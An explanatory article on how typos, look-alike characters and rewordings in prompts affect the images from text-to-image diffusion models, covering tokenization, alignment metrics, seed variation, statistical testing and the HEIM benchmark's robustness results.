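# How misspelled and reworded prompts change the output of text-to-image diffusion models

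## How a prompt becomes an image, and what counts as a small change

A text-to-image diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Imagen and DALL-E 2. People make spelling mistakes in prompts, use British or American spelling, and put the words in whatever order occurs to them. A human illustrator would usually draw the same thing despite these differences. A diffusion model often does too, but sometimes one wrong letter makes an object disappear or turn into something else.

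Some researchers who have measured how misspelled and reworded prompts affect text-to-image models call the models robust, while others call them fragile. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. An experiment can measure the average harm from typos, the harm from the worst typo, or how often a typo does any harm. Comparing the results requires some knowledge of how a prompt guides the image, which changes to a prompt count as small, and how researchers score the match between an image and a text.

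### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion, an openly available model used in many of the experiments, first uses a tokenizer to split the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the prompt "a man riding a bicycle", each word is one token. The tokenizer also puts a start token in front and, as *STEDiff* (2026) describes, adds end tokens until the sequence is 77 tokens long. This prompt gets 71 end tokens.

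The text encoder, a neural network, then turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Imagen uses the encoder of T5, a language model, and later generators use larger language models. In CLIP's encoder, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Misspelling "man" therefore also changes the vectors for "riding" and "bicycle", but misspelling "bicycle" doesn't change the vector for "man". Either misspelling changes the vectors for the end tokens, which come after all the others. The end tokens carry much of the prompt's content. In *STEDiff*'s experiments, a single end token gave an image similar to the one from the full set.

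The picture itself starts as random noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the design on which Stable Diffusion rests. Their system works on a compressed version of the image, the latent, because computing on full-size pixels is expensive. In training, the system adds noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a real image. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the text vectors $\tau(c)$ for the caption $c$, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

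$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(c)) \rVert^2\,\right].$$

To generate an image, the system samples a latent of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, the system removes part of that noise, and this repeats many times. A decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

The text enters at every one of these steps, through a mechanism called cross-attention. The network computes a query for each location in the latent, and a key and a value for each token, and combines them as

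$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the similarity between a location's query and all the keys into weights that add up to one, and the location receives a mixture of the values in those proportions. *A-STAR* (2023) displays such weights as maps over the picture: for the words "cat" and "bird", the high weights lie where the cat and the bird appear. Since keys and values both come from the token's vector, a change in the vector can affect where in the picture a word has its influence as well as what it contributes there.

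The seed is the number that fixes the random noise. The system produces the same image again if the prompt, seed and settings stay the same, and a different image if the seed changes. A prompt $c$ therefore defines a probability distribution over images $x$, written $p(x|c)$, and each generated image is one draw from it. This makes typos harder to study in image generators than in classifiers, where the tester only checks whether the label has changed. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProTIP* that the tester of a diffusion model has to compare the distributions for the original and changed prompts, and can learn about each only by generating images, which takes considerable computation. Comparing one image from each spelling proves little, because two images from the *same* spelling also differ when their seeds differ. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) typically used 15 images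 per prompt in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*.

### What a misspelling does to the tokens

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with a statistical procedure such as byte-pair encoding, which keeps frequent strings of letters whole and splits rare ones into pieces. CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens comes from byte-pair encoding. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2023) illustrates tokenization in T5, Imagen's encoder, with the sentence "I saw two elephants at the zoo yesterday." The tokenizer splits "elephants" into two tokens, "elephant" and "s", numbered 17926 and 7, and splits "zoo" into single letters. The network receives these numbers, each of which points to a row in a table of vectors, but the number 17926 doesn't indicate that the word starts with an e or contains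 a ph.

When someone misspells a common word, its token usually drops out of the input and several others take its place. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of fourteen tokenizers for language models, includes the word "doctor" with its last two letters swapped:

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
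| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

CLIP's tokenizer has its own vocabulary and may split the word differently, but the mechanism is the same. The fragments can also add meanings of their own. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg".

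People can see that "doctor" and "doctro" are close because they have the same letters in nearly the same order. ByT5, which splits text into bytes (for English, single letters), preserves that closeness. In the other three rows of the table, that closeness is lost. The token for "doctor" has no more in common with "doct" and "ro" than with any other pair of tokens. A network can learn the connection only from training text in which the fragments appear where "doctor" normally would. It has to learn such connections even between variants of a correctly spelled word, but it has far more examples of those than of rare misspellings. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, wrote "strawberry" with various capitals, spaces and punctuation marks and found that GPT-4's tokenizer needed 22 different tokens to cover the variants.

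Networks partly learn to recognize a word from its pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tested this with words that are single tokens for the language model Llama2-7B. One test split the correctly spelled word into arbitrary pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". The other introduced a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter. The paper then checked, at each layer, whether the internal vector at the last piece was closest to the original word's vector. At the best layer, it was for more than 80% of the split words but only about 40% of the misspelled ones. The model can therefore mostly undo the splitting alone, but wrong letters make the word harder to recover. Llama2-7B is a general language model, so these percentages do not transfer to CLIP.

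Liu and colleagues measured how much a text encoder retains about letters. They call an encoder "character-blind" if its input carries no information about the letters inside a token, and "character-aware" if it does. In their test, WikiSpell, the input is a word and the correct output is the same word with spaces between the letters. They left the encoder unchanged and trained only the part that produces the output, so the spelling had to come from the encoder's vectors. On the most common 1% of English words, the smallest T5 model, which is character-blind, was right 14% of the time, and the largest, whose encoder Imagen uses, was right 66% of the time. The smallest ByT5 model, which is character-aware, was right 97% of the time.

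The small T5 models were worse at spelling common words than rare ones because T5 represents 87% of the most common words as single tokens, which don't show the model the letters inside them. Rare words are split into pieces that also occur in other words, so practice on those words helps the model spell them, but it does little for a word that has its own token. When Liu and colleagues trained the whole of the largest T5 model, including its encoder, accuracy rose from 65% to 90% on the rarest words but only from 66% to 68% on the most common ones. A much larger model can make up for the missing letters. PaLM, a character-blind language model with 540 billion parameters, spelled over 99% of English words correctly after 20 examples, but no image generator of the time had a text encoder anywhere near that size.

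The same team then trained image generators with each kind of encoder and had them draw signs bearing a given word. The character-aware versions spelled better, beating competing models by more than 30 percentage points on rare words. But when a prompt didn't ask for writing in the picture, generators with purely byte-based encoders produced images that matched the prompt less well. The team combined the strengths of both encoders by joining a small ByT5 to the large T5.

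These experiments concern words that appear *in* the picture. They show that the usual encoders lack information about letters, which is a plausible reason for trouble with typos, but the experiments did not test misspelled prompts. *TokSuite* did test misspelled input, though on language models answering questions, and found that access to letters helped with some errors but not others. With English spelling errors, the model using ByT5's tokenizer lost 6% of its accuracy, against an average of 14% for all fourteen models. With slips to a neighbouring key, the ByT5 version lost 19% and the Llama-3.2 version 12%.

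### Kinds of small change

A perturbation is a small change to a prompt. It can affect a single character or every word. The table sorts the common kinds, using variations on a prompt from Gao and colleagues, "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky." The typo, look-alike and sound-alike examples are theirs.

| Kind of change | Original wording | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | red ball … blue sky | rde ball … blue skky |
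| Look-alike character | red ball on | rêd ball 0n |
| Sound-alike spelling | red ball | read ball |
| Capitals and punctuation | A red ball on green grass. | a RED ball on green grass |
| Regional spelling | a gray sky | a grey sky |
| Synonym | under a blue sky | beneath a blue sky |
| Reordering | a red ball under a blue sky | under a blue sky, a red ball |
| Full paraphrase | a red ball on green grass | a ball, red in colour, lying on a lawn |

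Small changes to a prompt affect its tokens in different ways. Typos and look-alike characters tend to break a word into fragments. A regional spelling or a synonym normally replaces one familiar token with another, so its effect depends on whether the encoder has learned to treat the two alike. Reordering may alter the vectors even when all the words stay the same, because each vector in CLIP depends on the tokens before it. Capitalization matters only in some systems, because some tokenizers, including CLIP's, first convert all text to lower case.

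The experiments mostly concern perturbations that preserve meaning, so a human reader would still expect the same picture. If the meaning changes, a different picture is the correct response and isn't evidence against the model. Keeping the meaning constant is difficult. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, changing one letter turns "a red ball" into "a red bell", and the model should then draw a bell. Some strings have no single right reading. For example, "prohection", from *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know* (2022), is one letter away from both "projection" and "protection". Gao and colleagues' sound-alike, "read ball", contains a correctly spelled English word, but not the intended one.

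Typos of this sort don't break a word into fragments, but they replace it with a different word. *TokSuite* includes the question of how many days there are in a week, with "week" changed to "weak". Both words have their own tokens, yet the change made six of the fourteen models fail. People can easily infer "week" from the rest of the question, but nothing else in "a red bell" suggests a typo.

Automatically replacing whole words is riskier still. Gao and colleagues tried two existing programs, BERTAttack and PWWS, which swap words to mislead language models. One changed a white cat on a windowsill to a green cat, and the other changed a wooden chair in the sand to "a wooden chairwoman sitting in the baroness". Gao and colleagues explain that such programs suit tasks like judging whether a review is positive, where one odd word hardly affects the result. In a prompt, nearly every noun and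 adjective describes something to draw. The researchers therefore left out word replacement and used only errors that people make when typing.

Zhang and colleagues accept a changed prompt only if CLIP's text encoder gives it a vector sufficiently similar to the original's. This filter can remove some changes of meaning, but it is biased. It may discard typos that are harmless to a human reader but move CLIP's vector far from the original, and those typos are likely to spoil an image in Stable Diffusion. Only human readers can settle whether a change preserves the meaning, and few experiments can have them check every prompt.

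### Random typos, searched typos and edit distance

Experiments that use the same kinds of typo can still differ in how they choose them. A random typo is chosen by chance, regardless of its effect on the image. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, set a rate, such as 10% of the words, and choose at random whether to insert, replace, swap or delete a letter or hit a neighbouring key. "A white dog" may become "a white daog". A searched typo is also a plausible spelling error, but it is chosen by a program that tries several candidates and keeps the one that changes the images most, as in the work of Gao and colleagues. Results with random typos suggest what a careless typist can expect, to the extent that the random errors resemble real ones. Results with searched typos indicate how bad a plausible error can be, but not how often such an error occurs.

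The usual measure of a typo's size is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The distance from "sky" to "skky" is 1. The distance from "red" to "rde" is 2, because swapping two letters does not count as a single operation. Edit distance ignores meaning, so the synonyms "under" and "beneath" are 6 apart, while "ball" and "bell" are only 1 apart.

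### Scoring the match between image and text

Researchers test whether a perturbation did damage by measuring alignment, which is how well an image matches a text. They must compare the image with the *original* prompt, because the question is whether the misspelled prompt still produces what the user wanted. People can rate alignment, but rating thousands of images is slow and expensive, so most experiments use an automatic score.

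The most common one is CLIPScore. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed it for grading captions of existing images. CLIP has an image encoder as well as a text encoder, and its training on 400 million images with captions pushed the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. With $\mathbf{v}$ for the image vector and $\mathbf{c}$ for the text vector, the score is

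$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}),\, 0).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice, Hessel and colleagues saw values from about 0 to 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to stretch the range to roughly 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues multiply by 100 instead, as do Zhang and colleagues. A score of 28 on their scale equals 0.70 on the original one, and a drop of four points is about a tenth of the range seen in practice.

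CLIPScore agreed with human ratings of captions better than older metrics did, including ones that compare a caption with others written by people. It detects wrong objects reasonably well. Given a true caption and a copy with one noun swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", it scored the true one higher in 87% of cases. It is weaker at judging how the parts of a scene relate to each other. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIP's text encoder as prone to treating a sentence as a "bag of words", so that it encodes "a horse eating grass" and "grass eating a horse" in much the same way. On Winoground, a test made of such pairs, CLIPScore correctly matched both images to both captions in 7.8% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people. An experiment that relies on CLIPScore may therefore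 detect a typo that removes an object but miss one that puts it in the wrong place. Stable Diffusion also depends on CLIP, so the generator and the score may share the same weaknesses.

Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore as an alternative. It uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. The score for an image $i$ and a text $t$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes" when the question is whether the figure shows $t$:

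$$\text{VQAScore}(i, t) = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid i,\, q(t)),$$

where $q(t)$ is the text in the form of that question. Because the model processes the image and the whole question together, it can distinguish the moon over the cow from the cow over the moon. On Winoground and a similar test, VQAScore did two to five times as well as scores like CLIPScore. The question remains in use: *DEPICT* (2026), a newer metric, includes it word for word as one of its components. The value depends on which vision-language model supplies the answer, however, so VQAScores from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same one.

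## How much images vary when the wording stays the same

A new seed changes the image even when the prompt stays the same, so a researcher studying a typo's effect first has to measure how much images from the same prompt usually differ. The researcher can then judge whether images from the correct and misspelled prompts differ more than that.

Images can vary widely even when the wording stays the same. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) generated images from 1,000 prompts and made two variants of each image, one with the same seed but a single style phrase changed, and one with the same prompt but a new seed. The new seed changed the image more. On LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visible difference, the median distance from the original image was about 0.7 with a new seed and 0.4 with a new style phrase. The distance between CLIP's image vectors was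 about 0.19 and 0.12 respectively. If an experimenter changes the spelling and the seed together, most of the difference may therefore come from the seed.

Liu and Chilton (2021), in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, made a similar comparison with VQGAN+CLIP, a system from before diffusion models became standard. They combined 12 subjects with 12 styles. For each combination, they generated nine images from different rewordings, such as "an abstract painting of love" and "love in the style of abstract art", and nine from one wording with different seeds. Two raters marked any image that was clearly better or worse than the other eight. Changing the seed produced a significant number of these outliers (p < 0.01), but rewording the prompt did not (p = 0.55). However, the raters agreed about the rewordings no more often than expected by chance, so the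 experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

### W1KP, a scale for variation

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures*, developed a measure of how much a set of images varies, called W1KP. It starts from DreamSim, an existing measure of visual difference that turns each image into a vector. Tang and colleagues take the ordinary straight-line distance $d$ between two vectors. Since a raw distance means little to a reader, they convert it to a percentile $F(d)$, the share of reference pairs that are no further apart. The reference set has 10,000 image pairs per generator, made from 1,000 prompts in DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by users. For a set of $n$ images, the score is one minus the average percentile over all pairs:

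$$\text{W1KP} = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} F\big(d(I_i, I_j)\big).$$

A high score means the images are alike. DALL-E 3's images scored 0.68 for "orange ball against white background", and some showed the fruit. The score rose to 0.99 for "a matte orange ball in the center against a pure white background".

To choose the underlying distance measure, Tang and colleagues collected three test sets of 1,500 image triplets, one each for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Imagen and DALL-E 3. All three images in a triplet came from the same prompt. For each triplet, five crowd workers picked which of two images looked more like the third. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each measure agreed with the majority, where guessing would give 50%.

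| Measure | SDXL | Imagen | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel distance | 55.4 | 63.3 | 60.1 |
| LPIPS | 68.6 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| CLIP image vectors | 72.4 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Original DreamSim | 75.0 | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| DreamSim as used in W1KP | 75.2 | 77.5 | 78.3 |

Most of the advantage comes from DreamSim itself, and the change to straight-line distance adds less than half a point.

For the calibration, other workers graded the similarity of 1,500 pairs of images, with both images in a pair generated from the same prompt. They judged about 40% of the pairs to have low similarity or none. Tang and colleagues then looked for the score cutoffs that best reproduced these grades. Scores below 0.2 mean no similarity, 0.2 to 0.4 low, 0.4 to 0.85 medium, and above 0.85 high. These cutoffs put 78% of pairs in the right category, while individual workers averaged 80%.

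### Which prompts and models vary more

Tang and colleagues also examined which prompts give varied images. They used each generator to make 20 images for each of 1,000 DiffusionDB prompts, then correlated how similar the images were with 56 features of the text. Images were more alike when the prompt had more words (correlation 0.30), more concrete words (0.25) or an adjective before a noun (0.21). They were more varied when the words had more senses (−0.18) or longer CLIP vectors (−0.31). These correlations are modest, but an experiment with 500 single-word prompts confirmed the effects of concreteness, word senses and vector length. For example, the abstract word "concept" gave more varied images than "cowboy", and "saw", which has several senses, gave more varied images than "tomato".

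The effect of length also appears in newer models. In *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) compared prompts of 250 to 450 words with versions cut to the first sentence or the first three sentences. The longer prompts gave less varied images in SD3.5-Large, Flux.1-Krea-Dev, CogView4 and Qwen-Image. Even details that the prompt left open, such as a person's hairstyle, varied less.

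Rewording a prompt can change how much the images vary as well as what they show. A paraphrase that adds detail may narrow the range of images without making any of them wrong. A careful comparison therefore measures how much the images vary under both wordings, not just the original.

The amount of variation also depends on the generator. When Tang and colleagues generated 300 images for each of 50 prompts, Imagen began to produce near-repeats after 10 to 50 seeds, and SDXL and DALL-E 3 after 50 to 200. Distilled models, which developers train to finish an image in a few steps instead of dozens, often vary even less. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, show sets of very similar images from SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell, and *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in few-step models generally.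 How much these models vary depends on the training method, though. *TwinFlow* (2025) compared two one-step versions of Qwen-Image and measured an average LPIPS distance between seeds of 0.30 for one and 0.50 for the other.

A typo that shifts the images by a given amount is easier to detect in a model whose images vary little when the prompt stays the same. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language models. On one medical task, changing the prompt shifted the answers of a small and a large model by almost the same amount. The shift was statistically significant only for the large model, whose answers to an unchanged prompt varied less than half as much as the small model's.

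### Comparing two wordings

The comparison has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a user picks one of several rewordings $c'$ at random and generates an image $X$ from it. Ruan and colleagues split the total unpredictability of the image, its entropy $H$, into two parts:

$$H(X) = \sum_{c'} p(c')\,H(X \mid c') + I(X; C').$$

The sum is the average variation within a single wording. The last term, the mutual information, is how much one can learn from the image about which wording produced it. If the rewordings make no difference, this term is zero. Researchers can't calculate these quantities exactly for real images, but they can compare the distances between images from the same wording with the distances between images from different wordings.

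This example uses invented numbers. A generator draws three images for "a man riding a bicycle" (A1 to A3) and three for "a man riding a bicylce" (B1 to B3), each from a different seed. The table gives the distance between each pair of images on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| **A2** | | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
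| **A3** | | | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| **B1** | | | | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| **B2** | | | | | 0.54 |

On average, the six pairs with the same spelling are 0.49 apart and the nine pairs with different spellings are 0.62 apart, a gap of 0.13. Single pairs can be misleading, since A1 and A3 share a spelling but are further apart (0.58) than A3 and B1 (0.54), which have different spellings.

A permutation test checks how easily chance could produce such a gap. If the typo has no effect, all six images come from the same distribution and the labels A and B are arbitrary. The researcher can then reassign the labels in every possible way and recalculate the gap each time. There are ten ways to divide six images into two groups of three. The original division gives a gap of 0.13, and the next largest is 0.04. One division in ten therefore has a gap of at least 0.13, so the p-value is 0.1.

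This misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but three images per spelling can never give a p-value below 0.1, no matter how much damage the typo does. With four images per spelling the minimum is 1 in 35, or about 0.03. With 15, the number that Gao and colleagues typically used, there are about 78 million divisions, so a program tries a random sample of $B$ of them and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of gaps at least as large as the observed one}}{1 + B}.$$

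In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) set out a test of this kind for text. They stress that the program must shuffle the outputs, not the distances, because distances that share an output are not independent. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference of the kind the chosen distance can detect, so the perturbation may still be harmful. *PT-MMD* (2019) applies the same shuffling to sets of images but measures the gap with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can also serve as the target in a search for damaging typos. Zhang and colleagues save computation by testing in stages and stopping once the evidence is clear.

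With enough images, a test can give a low p-value for a difference too small to matter, so the size of the difference is as important as the p-value. Even when a change to the prompt affects the output more than repeated sampling of the same prompt does, other changes in wording might affect it just as much. Yang and colleagues tested four changes to medical prompts, including swapping the patient's gender, on two language models and three tasks. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the change had more effect than repeated sampling. In 12 of those 14, it did not have significantly more effect than an ordinary paraphrase. Similarly, to show that typos are worse than other small changes, an experiment must compare them with a harmless rewording as well as the unchanged prompt.

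### What fixing the seed controls

Many experiments reduce the random variation by using the same seeds for both wordings. The seed determines the initial noise and, in some samplers, further noise added during generation. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) switched seeds partway through generation in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and found that, of the two, only the initial noise had a visible effect.

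The same paper used 1,024 seeds to generate about 46 million images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo. A classifier trained on some of these images identified the seed used for a new image with over 99.9% accuracy. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale images, and others produced images with a border. With the same seed, an object such as a horse stayed in much the same position when the adjective in the prompt changed. Using the same seed for each prompt therefore removes some of the differences in layout and style that the wording didn't cause.

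Even with a fixed seed, changing a word in the prompt can change the layout of the image. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) kept the seed and changed "lemon cake" to other kinds of cake, and Imagen produced images with a completely different structure. This happens because the layout depends on how the noise interacts with the text vectors through cross-attention.

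Fixing the seed also removes the natural baseline. The same prompt with the same seed gives the same image, so the baseline distance is zero, and almost any change to the text vectors will produce a larger one. To judge whether a difference is large, the researcher still needs images of the unchanged prompt from other seeds, which some paired tests of rewordings lack. Images that share a seed are also not independent, so the researcher can't shuffle them freely as in the bicycle example. A common alternative is to average the within-pair difference in alignment score over many seeds.

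Measuring the effect of a wording change takes many seeds because some are consistently better than others. In *TIAM*, Grimal, Le Borgne and colleagues used the same 64 seeds for 552 prompts of the form "a photo of a car and an elephant", and checked with an object detector whether both objects appeared. The success rate varied considerably between seeds in all six systems, and the differences between seeds were larger than those between the systems' averages. They argue that each model has its own good and bad seeds, and they recommend at least 32 images per prompt. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) later found that some seeds were significantly more reliable at drawing the right number of objects and placing them correctly. If an experiment uses only a few seeds, its estimate of the harm from a typo may depend heavily on which ones it used.

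### Ten paraphrases and ten starting noises

Researchers can study wording and noise together by combining every wording with every starting noise. Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, although their subject was inversion, a technique for recovering the starting noise from a finished image. They generated an image from a known noise, ran the process backwards to estimate that noise, and generated the image again from the estimate. They then compared the two images pixel by pixel using PSNR, a score in decibels (dB) that is higher when the images match more closely.

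The score measures how well the system reconstructs an image, not whether the image fits the prompt or how it differs from images for other wordings. A perfect picture of a cat may reconstruct badly, so the results are only indirect evidence about generation. Reconstruction and generation do have some connection, because reconstruction tended to be worse for prompts that pushed generation further from the path it would take without a prompt (correlation −0.69).

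In their main experiment, Zeng and colleagues combined 700 prompts about different subjects with the same ten noises. The prompt explained 38.9% of the variance in the score, and the noise only 0.56%. The noise's share was small because no noise was much better or worse than the others across all prompts, but the noise could still be decisive for a particular prompt. With "a plant against a wall", for example, one noise gave 8.62 dB, a failure, and another gave 64.50 dB, an almost exact copy.

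In a smaller experiment, Zeng and colleagues used ChatGPT to write ten paraphrases for each of three concepts, then averaged each paraphrase's score over ten noise samples.

| Concept | Lowest paraphrase average | Highest paraphrase average |
|---|---|---|
| A cat on a wooden table | 30.34 dB | 54.32 dB |
| A squirrel on a wooden fence | 12.78 dB | 17.08 dB |
| The Great Wave off Kanagawa | 7.70 dB | 12.84 dB |

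They conclude that wording can determine whether a borderline concept such as the cat succeeds or fails, while the other two are difficult under any wording. The cat result is less certain because the lowest-scoring paraphrase, "a cat positioned on top of a brown wooden table", adds a colour and so doesn't quite preserve the meaning.

Chance may also explain much of the range. In a group of ten borderline prompts from the main experiment, the scores had a standard deviation of about 23 dB. If the cat prompts' scores vary as much from noise to noise, an average over ten noises has a standard error of about 7 dB. Ten equally good paraphrases would then typically span about 23 dB by chance alone, and the observed span is 24 dB. These chance differences would partly cancel out if all the paraphrases used the same noises and tended to fail on the same ones. Zeng and colleagues write that the noises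 were the same, but in a figure caption they describe them as randomly sampled.

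## Random typos across 26 models: the HEIM benchmark

The main evidence that ordinary typos do little harm on average comes from HEIM, a benchmark that Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. They tested 26 image generators on twelve aspects, including realism, bias, speed and robustness. They call a model robust if its images match the text equally well after a change to the prompt that preserves its meaning.

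The 26 systems included nearly every image generator available to researchers in July 2023. Seventeen were versions of Stable Diffusion or systems built on it, such as Openjourney, which was trained further on images from the commercial generator Midjourney. The others were DALL-E 2, three sizes of DeepFloyd-IF (which uses a T5 text encoder, as Imagen does) and five systems that don't use diffusion. One entry, Lexica Search, searches a collection of existing Stable Diffusion images instead of generating new ones.

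### How HEIM misspells a caption

The prompts came from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with captions written by people. Lee and colleagues changed each caption in four steps:

1. Put all letters in lower case.
2. Contract phrases where possible, for example "she is" to "she's".
3. Replace each word, with a probability of 0.1, by a common misspelling of it.
4. Replace each space with one, two or three spaces.

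Only the third step produces spelling errors, and it leaves many captions unchanged. Even if every word in a ten-word caption has a common misspelling, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that none of them is misspelled. The chance is higher for captions with words like "a" and "in", which have almost no common misspellings. In the paper's own example, "A horse standing in a field that is genetically part zebra" becomes "a horse standing in a field that's genetically part zebra", with every word spelled correctly. In the conference version, Lee and colleagues illustrate robustness with a caption about a man serving hot dogs, in which only the capital letter and the spacing change.

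Stable Diffusion receives exactly the same tokens for the altered hot dog caption as for the original, because CLIP's tokenizer converts text to lower case and ignores repeated spaces. Any difference between the two sets of images must then come from the seeds.

The misspellings are also mild. Many people make the same common errors, so these probably appear in the encoders' training text more often than random typos do.

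### The ratings

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, rated how well each image matched its description. The scale ran from 1 ("does not match at all") to 5 ("matches exactly"), with 2 for significant discrepancies, 3 for several minor ones and 4 for a few minor ones. At least five workers rated each image, and each aspect of the benchmark had at least 100 images.

About half of the models scored lower with the altered captions, and none lost more than 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues call these drops minor and the models robust. They don't report the typo results for individual models, and their summary table, which compares the models on most of the other aspects, has no column for robustness. HEIM also measures the change in CLIPScore, but they give no figure for it and base their conclusion on the human ratings. The human ratings are better evidence, since CLIPScore's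 correlation with human-rated alignment across the benchmark was only 0.42.

HEIM's result is compatible with the altered captions having no average effect. If they had none, about half of the models would still score lower by chance. If ratings typically differ by about one point from image to image and each average comes from 100 images, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.14, so a few drops of 0.2 among 26 models would not be surprising.

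Lee and colleagues also rewrote the captions in other ways, which helps to put 0.2 points in perspective.

| Change to the captions | Model | Change in alignment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Most affected model | at most −0.2 |
| African American English | Openjourney | −0.25 |
| Spanish translation | DALL-E 2 | −0.16 |
| Chinese translation | DALL-E 2 | −0.54 |
| Hindi translation | DALL-E 2 | −2.64 |

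Hindi prompts lowered DALL-E 2's alignment from 4.44, the highest of all the models, to about 1.8, which is worse than "significant discrepancies". The largest typo effect is closer to that of translating the captions into Spanish, which DALL-E 2 handles well. The dialect test partly resembles a spelling test, because it replaces words such as "girl" with "gurl". The later benchmark DialectGen instead uses regional words for things. About half of the models lost alignment in the dialect test, as with typos.

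### What an average drop of 0.2 can mean

The average drop is the share of prompts that get worse multiplied by how much worse they get. Very different patterns can produce the same number:

| Share of prompts affected | Drop for each affected prompt | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 points | 0.2 |
| 20% | 1 point | 0.2 |
| 5% | 4 points | 0.2 |

Few users would notice the first pattern. In the third, one prompt in twenty goes from a perfect match to no match. This is realistic, because searches for damaging typos show that a single plausible error can sometimes ruin an image. Readers can't tell from HEIM's published averages which of the three patterns occurred.

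A sample of 100 prompts would almost certainly contain some of these total failures. If they affect one prompt in twenty, the chance of drawing none is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. The average, however, might not differ clearly from zero. The failures alone give the change in rating a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 4^2 = 0.76$. If different seeds and raters add a standard deviation of one point, the total variance is 1.76, and the standard error of the average is

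$$\sqrt{\frac{1.76}{100}} \approx 0.13.$$

A true drop of 0.2 is then only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 threshold would require about 350 prompts. Rarer failures are even harder to detect. If one prompt in a hundred fails completely, the average falls by only 0.04, and a sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

The captions without spelling errors reduce the average drop further. If half of the captions are misspelled and only their scores fall, an average drop of 0.2 over all captions means an average drop of 0.4 over the misspelled ones.

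Counting failures would be more informative than averaging. Researchers could count how many of only the misspelled captions lose two points or more, then compare this with how often two images from the same correct caption differ by that much. Lee and colleagues released their images and ratings, so others could attempt this without generating new images.

### Heavier typos in two models

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested twelve models that work with images and text on five tasks. They reached a less favourable conclusion, that such models are not robust. The image generators they tested were Stable Diffusion and GLIDE, an earlier diffusion model from OpenAI.

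Qiu and colleagues took 5,000 captions from COCO, each for a different photograph, and perturbed them in 16 ways. Six change characters, five change words, and five rephrase the whole sentence, for instance by translating it into German and back. The character and word changes come in five levels of severity. The generators produced 4, 8 or 16 images for each caption.

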